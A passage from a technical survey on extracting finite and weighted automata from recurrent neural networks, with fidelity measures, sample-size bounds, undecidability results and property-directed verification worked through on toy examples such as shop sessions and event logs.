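The method exactly recovered the structure of the small PDFAs that had generated the training data for all three cyclic languages and for probabilistic versions of the seven Tomita languages. Extraction took about a minute for each Tomita language. The method did badly on the larger SPiCe languages. The table could hold at most 5,000 prefixes, so a count of 4,999 states means the algorithm was still finding new distinct rows when it hit the limit. On the 60-symbol language, the resulting PDFA got the most likely next symbol wrong more than half the time.

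The n-grams easily did best on those languages, using only counts from five million sampled strings. They are also PDFAs, whose states are the last few symbols, so a model checker could accept them as input too. But the n-gram for the 60-symbol language had 127,817 table entries, and no n-gram can represent a dependency longer than its window. On the cyclic languages, the n-grams were wrong at 12% to 19% of positions.

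### Hankel matrices

Some languages have no finite PDFA but can be described by a small weighted automaton. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.1. The first toss is heads with probability 0.5. After one head, the probability that the next toss is heads rises to 0.82, and after two heads to 0.89. This probability depends on how many more heads than tails have come up, and that difference can grow without limit, so a deterministic automaton needs infinitely many states. A weighted automaton needs only two, one per coin. In "An L* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages", Pasti, Karagöz and colleagues (2024) give an exact version of L* for weighted languages that have a deterministic automaton, and note that many don't.

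Weighted automata can be found using a Hankel matrix, which has a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. Each entry is the value of the joined string, here the probability of the whole string. L* requires a new row to match an existing one, but for a weighted automaton it only has to be a linear combination of existing rows, such as three times one minus twice another. The rank of the matrix is the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others. By a theorem from the 1970s, some weighted automaton computes the function if and only if this rank is finite, and the rank is then the smallest number of states needed.

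Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, apply this to recurrent networks. They choose a finite set of prefixes and suffixes, fill in the matrix $H$ by querying the network, and fill in one further matrix $H_\sigma$ for each symbol σ, with σ inserted between prefix and suffix. They then factor $H$ into a product $PS$ and read off the automaton:

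$$\alpha = h_S\,S^+, \qquad M_\sigma = P^+ H_\sigma S^+, \qquad \beta = P^+ h_P.$$

Here $h_S$ is the row of $H$ for the empty prefix, $h_P$ is the column for the empty suffix, and the plus sign denotes the pseudo-inverse, which is used in place of the inverse when a matrix has none.

A two-by-two case with a single symbol shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the strings should have probabilities that halve with each a: 0.5 for the empty string, then 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. The network has learned this imperfectly and gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.065. With the empty string and a as both prefixes and suffixes,

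$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_a = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.12 \\ 0.12 & 0.065 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the exact halving rule, the second row of $H$ would be half the first and the rank would be 1. The small errors raise it to 2. A singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into pieces of rank 1 and gives each a size, its singular value. In this case the sizes are 0.624 and 0.004, so the second piece is probably noise. Dropping it leaves an automaton with one state, which gives a string of n a's the value

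$$0.501 \times 0.495^n.$$

This gives 0.501, 0.248, 0.123 and 0.061 for the first four strings, a good fit. But the values of all strings now add up to about 0.992, so they no longer quite form a probability distribution.

Keeping both pieces gives an automaton with two states that matches all four of the network's numbers exactly. In a convenient form it is

$$\alpha = (1, 0), \quad M_a = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0.74 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \beta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

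The extracted automaton assigns the value −0.007 to a string of six a's and −0.07 to a string of ten. As the string gets longer, the values keep growing in magnitude and alternate in sign. Errors of at most 0.005 in the network's outputs were enough to cause this. The main decision in this method, called spectral extraction, is therefore how many singular values to keep. A perfect fit on the table is weak evidence that the automaton is accurate on longer strings.

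Ayache and colleagues tested the method on 48 synthetic problems from an earlier competition, with alphabets of 4 to 23 symbols and target machines of 6 to 73 states. They used up to 1,400 prefixes and 1,400 suffixes, and tried automata with up to 100 states. The automata's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a set of strings, was close to the networks' on all but two problems. The ranking score was above 0.8 on about 70% of the problems.

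Negative values were still common. In the settings with the best perplexity, between 0% and 41% of test strings had a negative value. The problem with 41% had a perplexity within about 0.1% of the network's, but its best ranking score at any setting was only 0.57. Perplexity can be this close because the calculation weights each string by its probability, and because Ayache and colleagues replace each negative value with $10^{-30}$ before taking the logarithm. They argue that the network must assign the affected strings extremely low probability, so treating them as impossible is a good approximation. This seems right for prediction but is less reassuring for verification, since a property such as "fails with probability at most 0.01" is about the unlikely strings.

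### Finding counterexamples by regression

Ayache and colleagues don't look inside the network or test whether the finished automaton is right. In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019) add an approximate equivalence query, much as Weiss and colleagues did for DFAs. They also build the automaton from a Hankel table and drop small singular values. They use regression only to look for counterexamples.

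After any string, the network has a state vector and the weighted automaton has a vector with one number per state. Okudono and colleagues use Gaussian process regression on the strings examined so far to fit a function from the network's vectors to the automaton's. They use this function to identify network states that correspond to similar vectors in the automaton. They then search for counterexamples by extending strings whose vectors are far from any already examined, and they stop exploring a region after a set number of visits. If the two outputs differ by 0.05 or more on a string, they add it to the table as a counterexample. The search may never end on its own, so they also stop it once the most promising candidate is longer than any training string.

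Their networks were LSTMs trained to imitate random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states, over 4 to 15 symbols, with outputs scaled between 0 and 1. When the training strings were a uniform sample, the extracted automata had a mean squared error of about 0.00044, or a typical error of about 0.02. The average run took 6,394 seconds. Plain breadth-first search with a large budget did slightly better in about the same time, so the regression helped little in this setting. It did help when the training data excluded certain patterns, because the network's behaviour on the excluded strings is then arbitrary, and a search that follows the network's states wastes less time on them.

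The extracted automata were somewhat larger than the originals, averaging 38 states when the originals had 20 states and a 15-symbol alphabet. They ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks. On a weighted version of balanced parentheses, which no weighted automaton can compute, the extracted automata handled nesting up to depth one, or depth two with a more thorough search.

### Counting moves between clusters

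None of these experiments used more than 60 different symbols, while a modest collection of film reviews contains 20,000 different words. Dong, Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2020) by removing the words from the automaton.

One method runs the training texts through a classifier, records the hidden state after each word, and groups these vectors with k-means. Each text becomes a sequence listing the cluster reached after each word, with the network's classification as the intended last symbol. For example, a review with nine words left after cleaning becomes 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and then P for positive. The method arranges the sequences in a tree that records how often each prefix occurs. An existing algorithm, AAlergia, then merges two nodes of the tree if they end in the same symbol and the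 sequences that follow them have similar probabilities. The merged tree is a probabilistic automaton. If it agrees with the network too rarely, the method adds a cluster and starts again.

With two clusters, a GRU trained on film reviews gave an automaton with five states: a start, one state per cluster, and the final states P and N. From cluster 0, the next step is P with probability 0.1155, N with 0.0033, cluster 0 again with 0.8413 and cluster 1 with 0.0399. From cluster 1, the probabilities are 0.0123 for P, 0.0702 for N, 0.0710 for cluster 0 and 0.8466 for cluster 1. If x and y are the probabilities of eventually reaching P from clusters 0 and 1, then

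$$x = 0.1155 + 0.8413x + 0.0399y, \qquad y = 0.0123 + 0.0710x + 0.8466y,$$

which gives x ≈ 0.85 and y ≈ 0.47. The example review ends in cluster 0, so the prediction is "positive". Dong and colleagues do this calculation with probabilistic model checking.

They tested the method on the Tomita languages, on balanced parentheses and on two sets of film reviews, one from Rotten Tomatoes and one of short reviews from IMDB. Fidelity averaged 94% across all of these. On the Rotten Tomatoes reviews it was 93% for an LSTM and 92% for a GRU, and on IMDB it was 95% and 86%. An older method that keeps only the most frequent move between clusters reached 52% to 65%. The query method for DFAs did about 3 percentage points better on the artificial languages, but it timed out after 400 seconds on both sets of reviews. More clusters usually meant more states. For the IMDB GRU, the automaton grew from 5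 states with two clusters to 1,505 with ten, but fidelity did not rise steadily.

These fidelity figures are not comparable with those of a model that reads the text itself. To classify a review, Dong and colleagues first run the network on it, convert the hidden states into clusters, and feed the clusters to the automaton. The network has therefore done nearly all the computation before the automaton starts. In the five-state example, the prediction depends only on the cluster of the last hidden state, and the network computes its own answer from that same hidden state. A score of 93% shows that the clusters preserve most of the information that determines the prediction, but it doesn't show that the automaton could replace the network.

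Dong and colleagues used the automaton to detect texts altered to fool the network. They took 1,000 reviews and 1,000 versions that an attack program had altered slightly, and flagged a text if the automaton gave the network's verdict only a narrow lead over the alternative. With the best number of clusters, an altered text had a narrower lead than an unaltered one in about 85% of pairs for Rotten Tomatoes and 93% for IMDB.

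### Keeping the words

In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022) kept the words in the automaton and gave each its own transition matrix. They extracted automata from two LSTM classifiers, one that sorts short texts into seven topics and one that labels Wikipedia comments as toxic or not.

Wei and colleagues' largest simplification was to cluster the few label probabilities a classifier outputs after each word, instead of its hidden states. With seven labels, 40 clusters can cover the possible outputs reasonably well. A language model with the same vocabulary would output a distribution over some 20,000 words at each step, which 40 clusters are unlikely to capture.

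Even so, the data are far too sparse. The topic dataset has 20,317 different words but only 205,927 words of text, so by their estimate half of the vocabulary occurs about twice or less. Each word needs a 40-by-40 matrix in which each row gives the next cluster for one current cluster. For a word that occurs twice, at least 38 of the 40 rows have no data.

Agreement with the network depends heavily on how the empty rows are filled. With zeros, the automaton agreed with the topic classifier on 26% of test texts, and with equal probabilities for all clusters, it agreed on 60%. Wei and colleagues reached 80% with a heuristic in which the automaton stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and otherwise follows the word's transitions from clusters with similar outputs. To preserve earlier context, they then gave every word, common or rare, an extra 0.4 probability of leaving the state unchanged.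 Finally, they generated more text by substituting synonyms and blanking out words. Agreement rose to 84% for topics and, with slightly different settings, to 94% for toxic comments. The whole extraction took 85 and 315 seconds, respectively.

These numbers are respectable for an approximation, and the method scales where L* doesn't. But for most rare words, the automaton's behaviour comes from the filling rule, not the network. If a model checker found that an unusual word changes a comment's classification from toxic to harmless, the filling rule would be the first explanation to check. A follow-up paper, *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), still treats sparse transitions and lost context as the two main problems.

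### What a probabilistic model checker accepts

A PDFA converts directly to a DTMC, as the Even and Odd example showed. If a property mentions particular symbols, the chain's states also have to record the last symbol. A PDFA with 5,000 states and 60 symbols then gives a chain of at most 300,000 states, which is manageable. However, the PDFA may not be accurate enough to check the property. If it gives a failure a probability of 0.01 per step and the tolerance is 0.1, the network's own probability could be anything from 0 to 0.11, so we can't tell whether the network meets a limit of 0.01.

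An automaton can be a Markov chain without being deterministic, as long as all its weights are probabilities. The two-coin automaton, which has two possible states after every toss, is one example, and the automata of Dong and colleagues are others. Their chains describe how the network's hidden states tend to move on texts like the training texts. We can use them to estimate how often such a text ends up positive, but not to find out what happens if the text contains the word "not", because the chains don't include words.

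The automata of Wei and colleagues have a matrix for each word but don't generate words. Each row of each matrix sums to 1, so once someone specifies how likely each word is, averaging the matrices with those probabilities as weights gives a DTMC. The more interesting question is about the worst case, namely whether the automaton gives any text a toxicity above 0.99. Azaria Paz proved in 1971 that no algorithm can answer such questions for every automaton that reads a string and accepts it with some probability. The question may still be easy to answer for particular automata, and a model checker can compute an upper bound by treating the next word as a free choice and finding the highest probability that any strategy for choosing words can achieve. The true maximum may be lower, because such a strategy may look at the automaton's current state before each choice, which the writer of a fixed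 text can't do.

The corresponding question has an answer for an automaton that generates strings and stops with probability 1. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so fewer than 100 strings can have a probability above 0.01. A search can find these strings by discarding every prefix whose probability is 0.01 or lower.

Spectral automata are the awkward case, because their weights can be negative. Sometimes a negative weight is only a matter of presentation. *Learning Weighted Automata over Principal Ideal Domains* (2019) uses the example of a function that gives a string of j a's the value $2^j - 1$. In its Hankel matrix, the row for aa is three times the row for a minus twice the row for the empty string, so the automaton built from these rows has a weight of −2, although no string has a negative value. The same function also has an automaton with the matrix

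$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has no negative entries. In general no such rewriting exists. As Ayache and colleagues point out, weighted automata can represent probability distributions that no automaton with ordinary probabilities can. Weiss and colleagues mention another way out, a restricted kind of weighted automaton whose values are squares and so can't be negative, with weights that one then normalizes.

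It is tempting to skip the model checker and solve the linear equations directly, since they don't require positive weights. The total value of all strings, for instance, is

$$\alpha\,(I - M)^{-1}\beta,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $M$ is the sum of the symbol matrices, provided that the values shrink fast enough for the sum to exist. For the two-state automaton with the alternating signs, they don't shrink, and there is no total. The formula nevertheless returns 0.992.

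## Measuring how far the extracted model agrees with the network

Fidelity means agreement between an extracted model and its network, regardless of how well the network does its task. There are five common ways to measure it. All of them depend on the sequences tested, so a figure like "94%" means little unless we know where the sequences came from and how long they were.

### Agreement on labels

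For a network that accepts or rejects sequences, the obvious measure is the share of sequences that the network and the extracted automaton label the same way. The sequences can come from a test set, a random generator or the automaton itself.

*Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple random string generator. At each step it stops with a fixed probability p and otherwise adds a symbol, with all symbols equally likely by default. The average length is 1/p − 1. With p = 0.1, the average is 9 symbols and only about 0.5% of strings reach 50, so an automaton that mislabels every string of 50 or more symbols, and no others, agrees with the network on about 99.5% of strings. With p = 0.01, about 60% of strings reach that length, and the same automaton agrees with the network on only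 about 40%.

How the test strings are chosen matters as much as their length. Khmelnitsky and colleagues searched for wrongly accepted strings in 138 pairings of a network with a specification. They tried three ways of choosing the strings, with a limit of five minutes per run. Random strings exposed a mistake in 94 pairings, strings generated from the current DFA in 109, and a search that favoured strings on which the network was nearly undecided in only 30. Using only the last method would have made these networks seem much more reliable.

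### Agreement on the next symbol

Language models need a comparison at every position in a sequence. Weiss and colleagues compute the word error rate between the extracted model and the network on 2,000 sequences sampled from the network. The term often has a different meaning. *Neural Network Based Nonlinear Weighted Finite Automata* (2017) uses it for the share of symbols in a test set that a model predicts wrongly, which measures accuracy rather than agreement. If the symbols come from a fair coin, even an exact copy of a perfect network will have an error rate of about 50%.

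The ranking score, NDCG, is more forgiving. Suppose the network gives a, b and c the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the extracted model puts b ahead of a. The word error rate counts this position as an error. The ranking score on the top two symbols is

$$\frac{0.4 + 0.5/\log_2 3}{0.5 + 0.4/\log_2 3} \approx 0.95,$$

where the division by log₂ 3, about 1.58, is the discount for second place. Neither measure uses the extracted model's probabilities, only their order. If that model gave a, b and c the probabilities 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, both scores would be perfect.

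Even a trivial model can get a high ranking score. Weiss and colleagues extracted a single-state PDFA, which makes the same prediction whatever it has read, and its ranking score was 0.891. The best n-gram for that language reached only 0.897. The PDFA did look worse on word error rate, at 0.376. So a report of a ranking score of 0.8 or 0.9 should include a trivial model's score for comparison. Weiss and colleagues compute the ranking score on 2,000 prefixes, but they take all the prefixes of each sampled sequence. These overlap heavily, so they are much weaker evidence than 2,000 separate sequences.

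The Kullback–Leibler divergence uses the probabilities. At a given position, it is the average of log(p/q) over symbols drawn from the network, where p is the network's probability for the symbol and q is the extracted model's. It is zero only if the two distributions are equal, and infinite if the extracted model gives zero probability to a symbol that the network can produce. But because it is an average, a rare symbol contributes little. If the network fails with probability 0.01 and the extracted model gives this a probability of 0.001, the divergence is 0.014, about the same as when a fair coin is modelled as landing heads 58% of the time.

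When the sequences are sampled from the network, a prefix that the network rarely generates hardly affects any of these scores, even if users often type it. Ayache and colleagues are therefore right to report results both on strings sampled from the network and on strings from the original task's test data. Their divergence is a sum over whole strings that weights each string by its probability under the network. On the sampled strings, this probability affects both how often a string appears and how much weight it gets, so a string 1,000 times less likely than another contributes, on average, about a million times less.

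### Distance between whole distributions

Total variation distance over whole sequences is the strictest of the five measures. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to the same set of sequences, so it bounds the error in any probability that a model checker computes.

Small differences at each step accumulate in the total variation distance. Under a tolerance of 0.1 per symbol, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 counts as equal to one that lands heads with probability 0.6. The total variation distance between them is 0.1 for one toss, 0.26 for ten and 0.69 for a hundred, because more tosses make the coins easier to tell apart by their number of heads. The distance therefore has to be reported with the sequence length used to compute it.

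If both models give exact probabilities for whole sequences, the distance is not hard to estimate. Let P(w) be the network's probability for the sequence w and Q(w) the extracted model's, and suppose that each adds up to 1 over all sequences. Then

$$d(P,Q) = \sum_w \max\bigl(0,\,P(w)-Q(w)\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\left[\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\right)\right].$$

The right-hand side is an average over sequences drawn from the network, so one can estimate it by sampling sequences, computing 1 − Q(w)/P(w) for each, replacing negative results with zero and taking the mean. The method does not apply to an automaton with negative weights, because its values are not probabilities.

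### How many sequences are enough

Suppose that N sequences, drawn independently from some distribution, show no disagreement at all. If the true disagreement rate were ε or more, each sequence would agree with probability at most 1 − ε. The probability that all N agree would then be at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le e^{-\varepsilon N},$$

which is no more than δ once

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

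For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this gives 2,996 sequences. The result is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee that, with confidence 1 − δ, the disagreement rate is below ε. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the alphabet, so the bound works equally well for very large models.

The measured agreement between the extracted model and the network holds only for the distribution that supplied the test sequences. The extracted model must also be final before those sequences are drawn, because a model adjusted to fit a sample will match the network on that sample even if it disagrees elsewhere.

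This bound no longer applies if the sample contains disagreements. Khmelnitsky and colleagues give a more general one, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) sequences to estimate any rate to within ε. For the same ε and δ, that is about 1.8 million. Most of these sequences are unnecessary when the sample contains no disagreement, and when they run L* they use a bound like the first, which needs fewer. Hoeffding's inequality suits the estimate of total variation distance because every term in the average lies between 0 and 1. About 18,400 sequences are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

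### Many proposals, and stopping early

L* makes many proposals and tests each one. If every test has a 5% chance of passing a bad automaton, fourteen bad proposals are enough to make it more likely than not that one of them passes. Angluin proposed a remedy herself, as *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) notes. Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine brought it to recurrent networks, and Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, set out the details. The i-th test may pass a bad automaton with probability at most δ/2^i. However many tests there are, these risks add up to no more than δ. Putting δ/2^i in place of δ in the basic bound gives

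$$N_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right).$$

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the first test needs 3,689 sequences, the tenth 9,927 and the hundredth about 72,300. These sample sizes are practical for small networks. In one experiment by Mayr and colleagues, the last test used about 203,000 strings, and the whole extraction took ten seconds on average.

The guarantee applies if some proposal eventually passes, which may never happen if no DFA matches the network. Mayr and colleagues therefore stop L* at a maximum number of states. The last proposal has then failed its test, with k disagreements, say. They prove a weaker bound on its error rate for this case, the largest value over all i of

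$$\frac{1}{N_i-k}\left(\varepsilon N_i + \ln\binom{N_i}{k}\right).$$

For ten disagreements and the same ε and δ, it comes to 1.9%. Their proof assumes k is fixed in advance, but in practice k is known only after the test, so the stated confidence is somewhat too high. Drawing a new sample after the extraction stops is simpler. Ten disagreements in 10,000 new strings put the error rate below 0.17% with 95% confidence.

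A smaller ε does not necessarily produce a better automaton. Mayr and colleagues extracted automata from a network trained on the behaviour of a cruise controller. With ε set to 0.01, the error bound they could actually give averaged 0.073, and with ε set to 0.001 it averaged 0.227. The observation table is the only part of a stopped extraction that needs no statistics, because its entries are the network's own outputs.

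### Why an exact test cannot replace sampling

As *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* notes, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether two DFAs accept the same strings, and the same is true of deterministic weighted automata. When a recurrent network replaces one of the automata, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

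*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) proves this for two networks, and *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves it for a network and a PDFA. Both proofs are for language models with one recurrent layer, weights that are exact fractions, and ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network can simulate any computer program, one step per symbol, because its numbers can have unlimited digits and so store an unlimited amount of memory.

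The proof takes an arbitrary program and builds a network over the single symbol a that runs it in the background. While the program is running, the network gives a and the stop symbol a probability of ½ each. If the program ever halts, the stop symbol gets about 0.73 at that step. A one-state PDFA that always gives each a probability of ½ is therefore equivalent to this network exactly when the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. No algorithm can compute a distance between the two models either, since the distance would be zero exactly when they are equivalent. Both results hold even if we consider only networks whose probabilities add up to 1, because the network in this construction is one of them. *Recurrent Neural Language Models and Weighted Automata* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2021) states the theorem for networks of that kind.

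Real networks have finite precision, so this argument does not apply to them. Limiting the length of the strings also removes the undecidability, but deciding equivalence can still take too much computation. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that deciding equivalence up to length m is at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the size of m in the theorem is its number of binary digits, so a limit of a million counts as an input of size 20. The practical obstacle is the number of strings. With 20 symbols, there are about ten trillion strings of length ten.

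A weaker question is whether any single string has probabilities that differ by more than c between the two models. If each model's probabilities add up to 1, a program can list strings and compare their probabilities until the list covers at least 1 − c of the probability under each model. Each remaining string then has probability at most c under both models, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than c. The program always finishes, but it may take extremely long. Chen and colleagues show that no computable function of a network's size bounds the length of its most probable string. The test is also of limited use because two models that never produce the same string can pass it, just as two distributions with no symbol in common can pass a tolerance on each symbol.

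This question is NP-hard when string length is limited. Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that this extends to LSTMs and GRUs, and to networks that store each number in two bits. But the network in their proof ignores its input. All the difficulty comes from the automaton, which is nondeterministic, so the proof doesn't cover PDFAs, which need a different argument. A PDFA that never stops within the length limit gives probability zero to every string within that limit. Comparing it with a network means searching those strings for one to which the network gives a probability above c. Chen and colleagues prove that this search is NP-complete for their ReLU networks when the limit is polynomial in the network's size.

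All of these results concern the worst case. Some trained networks may be easy to compare with an automaton, but the proofs don't show how to recognize them.

### A broken rule at 99.9% agreement

Suppose a network screens logs made up of 20 types of event, and must reject every log that contains "revoke". It does, except that it accepts any log in which "revoke", "renew" and "open" occur in direct succession.

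L* begins by asking about the empty log, the 20 logs with one event, and the 20 logs that consist of "revoke" and one further event. All 41 answers fit a DFA with two states, which accepts until the first "revoke" and rejects from then on. Suppose that the test uses random logs of ten events, with all types equally likely. The forbidden run of three events can start at any of eight positions, so the network and the DFA disagree on a share of about

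$$\frac{8}{20^3} = 0.001$$

of the logs. Label agreement is 99.9%.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first test uses 369 logs, and the DFA passes it with probability 0.999³⁶⁹, or about 69%. If it passes, L* stops, and its guarantee is true because the disagreement rate is below 1%. A model checker correctly finds that the DFA never accepts a log containing "revoke", but the network accepts every log with the three events in a row.

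A test with ε = 0.001 would probably catch this exception. But if the exception required a run of five particular events, we would need about 1.6 million random logs for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

The same two machines would get quite different scores on other logs. On random logs of 1,000 events, agreement drops to about 88%. If the software that writes the logs normally follows "revoke" with "renew" and "open", a third of real logs might contain the run, and agreement on real logs would be 67%.

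Mayr and colleagues found a similar problem in an LSTM that labels logs from Hadoop, a system for storing data across many computers, as normal or anomalous. Here the reassuring figure came from a labelled test set instead of an extracted automaton. On 33,600 test logs, the LSTM never labelled an anomalous log as normal. But thirteen types of message never occurred in the normal logs used for training, so a log that contains one of them should count as anomalous. When Mayr and colleagues searched for logs that contained one of these types and that the LSTM accepted as normal, they found the first within seconds.

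## Checking properties of recurrent networks through extracted automata

Mayr and colleagues found the Hadoop error quickly because they searched only for logs that broke a stated rule. Much of verification likewise consists of checking whether a network accepts any string that a specification forbids, which may not require a faithful copy of the whole network.

Here the specification is a DFA that accepts exactly the permitted strings. To check an extracted DFA, a program searches breadth-first through the pairs of states that the two DFAs reach on the same input, looking for a pair in which the extracted DFA accepts and the specification rejects. The number of pairs is at most the product of the two state counts, and the path to the first such pair gives a shortest forbidden string that the extracted DFA accepts. A specification can cover just one aspect of the task. For example, no DFA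 recognizes well-formed XML, but Khmelnitsky and colleagues point out that a DFA can require a closing tag somewhere after every opening tag.

Suppose a network screens sessions in an online shop. The symbol b means that the customer buys the contents of the cart, and a stands for any other action. The specification forbids two b's in a row, but the network has learned to reject only sessions that end in bb. It therefore rejects bb but violates the specification by accepting bba.

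### Extracting first and checking afterwards

When extraction comes first, a wrong DFA can cause both false alarms and false assurance.

Suppose someone runs L* on the shop network and tests each DFA it proposes against recorded sessions, none of which contains bb. L* queries the network on the empty string, a and b. The network accepts all three, so L* proposes a single-state DFA that accepts every string. This DFA agrees with the network on every recorded session, so the extraction stops. The model checker then reports that the DFA accepts bb, which is a false alarm because the network rejects bb.

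Now suppose that some recorded sessions end in bb, because the shop closes a session at that point. Someone who builds the automaton by clustering will see no transitions out of the state after bb, and may make the missing transitions loop back to that state. The resulting DFA rejects every string that contains bb. The model checker reports that the specification holds, although the network accepts bba.

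Mayr and colleagues got false alarms when they checked DFAs extracted from their cruise-controller network. The rule was that braking may occur only after acceleration, with no other braking in between. They tried fifteen times to extract a DFA, with a limit of 200 seconds per attempt. Seven attempts finished, and five of the resulting DFAs broke the rule, but the network rejected every counterexample that the model checker produced. For each of the five, they also generated two million random strings and found none that broke the rule and was accepted by both the DFA and the network.

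All seven DFAs had exceeded the limit on states, so they were poor models. But a DFA that passes its statistical test can also produce false violations. Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that the false violations of such a DFA have a total probability of at most ε, with the stated confidence. If the total probability of all its violations is below ε, every one of them may be false.

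### Checking every proposal

Running each counterexample through the network exposes false alarms. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues build this check into L* in *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, and call the result property-directed verification. They check each automaton L* proposes against the specification. If the automaton accepts a forbidden string, they run the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, the network violates the specification and the search ends. Otherwise the automaton is wrong about the string, and they return it to L* as a counterexample. They use random testing only when a proposed automaton satisfies the specification.

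On the shop network, L* again starts with the DFA that accepts everything, and the check returns bb. The network rejects bb, so L* adds b as a suffix and fills in a larger table:

| Prefix | Role | Followed by nothing | Followed by b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | state | 1 | 1 |
| b | state | 1 | 0 |
| bb | state | 0 | 0 |
| a | extension | 1 | 1 |
| ba | extension | 1 | 1 |
| bba | extension | 1 | 1 |
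| bbb | extension | 0 | 0 |

The row for bba matches the row for the empty string, so in the new DFA, reading a after bb leads back to the start state. The check returns bba, and the network accepts it, which confirms the violation. The whole search used eleven short strings, none of them random.

If the network had learned the rule correctly, both entries in the row for bba would have been 0, and the new DFA would have satisfied the specification. The procedure would then draw random strings and look for one that the network accepts and the DFA rejects. Any violation by the network would be such a string, because the DFA accepts no forbidden string. If the test finds none, the violation rate is below ε with the stated confidence.

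Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared three methods on LSTMs trained on random DFAs with up to 30 states and five symbols. They created specifications by making some rejecting states accepting in the DFA each network was trained on, which gave 138 pairs of networks and specifications. Each run had a ten-minute limit.

| Method | Pairings with a violation found | Average time | Average length of the violation | Average number of queries |
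|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract first, then check | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Extracting an automaton before checking it against the specification worked poorly. Most of the effort went into building a detailed model, which averaged 319 states compared with 26 for the property-directed method, and much of that detail was irrelevant to the specification.

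The comparison with random testing is less one-sided. The property-directed method was over four times as fast and its violations were a tenth as long, but random testing found more of them. The property-directed method found no violation in 29 pairings, at least 13 of which contained one. One reason may be that it samples fewer strings. With ε and δ both at 0.0005, it accepts its first proposal after about 16,600 strings without a disagreement, while the random tester could draw up to 16.6 million if time allowed.

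An extracted DFA can also help find more violations from a single one. In one case the violation was abcee, and the DFA had a loop on abce. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop between 1 and 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted all 100 strings. They then automated this test, counting a loop as faulty if more than 20 of the 100 strings were violations, and found faulty loops for 81 of the 109 violations. A faulty loop is probably more useful to someone repairing the network than a random string of 111 symbols.

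Another experiment tested the methods on networks that recognize contact sequences, chains of people along which an infection could have passed. The data recorded who met whom, and when, in places such as a hospital, a school and several workplaces. The specification ignored the times and required only that each person in the chain had met the next one at some point. The seven networks were about 99% accurate on test data, but all of them violated the specification. Random testing took 0.48 seconds on average and the property-directed method 0.41, while extracting an automaton first took almost eleven minutes. The violations that the property-directed method found were all pairs of people who had never met. These are easy to understand, but the training sequences contained 5 to 15 people, so a chain of two is outside the training range.

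### Learning only the violations

Mayr and colleagues instead use L* to learn a DFA for the violations themselves, which they call on-the-fly checking. A membership query returns yes only if the network accepts the string and the specification forbids it. If the learned DFA accepts nothing, the method has found no violation.

For the shop network, the answers for the empty string, a and b are all no, so L* first proposes the empty DFA. The method tests this DFA on random strings. Of the 1,024 strings of length ten, 624 contain bb but don't end in it, so the first or second random string will probably be a violation. L* can stop there, or it can continue until it has a DFA for all the violations. That DFA has five states because it has to track both whether bb has occurred and how the string ends, while three states are enough for the network itself.

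A non-empty result proves that the network violates the specification. L* creates an accepting state only after a query returns yes, and the string in that query is an actual violation. Other strings that the DFA accepts are only predicted violations, and someone should run them through the network before relying on them.

The specification can be a DFA or any other program that accepts or rejects individual strings, such as a parser or another network. In one experiment, Mayr and colleagues compared two networks, one trained on a Tomita language and the other on part of it. Both passed a check that they accepted only strings from the Tomita language. A direct comparison then showed that they disagreed, and that the second network rejected the empty string. The first check could not have revealed this because it covered only the strings the networks accept, so even a network that rejects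 everything would have passed.

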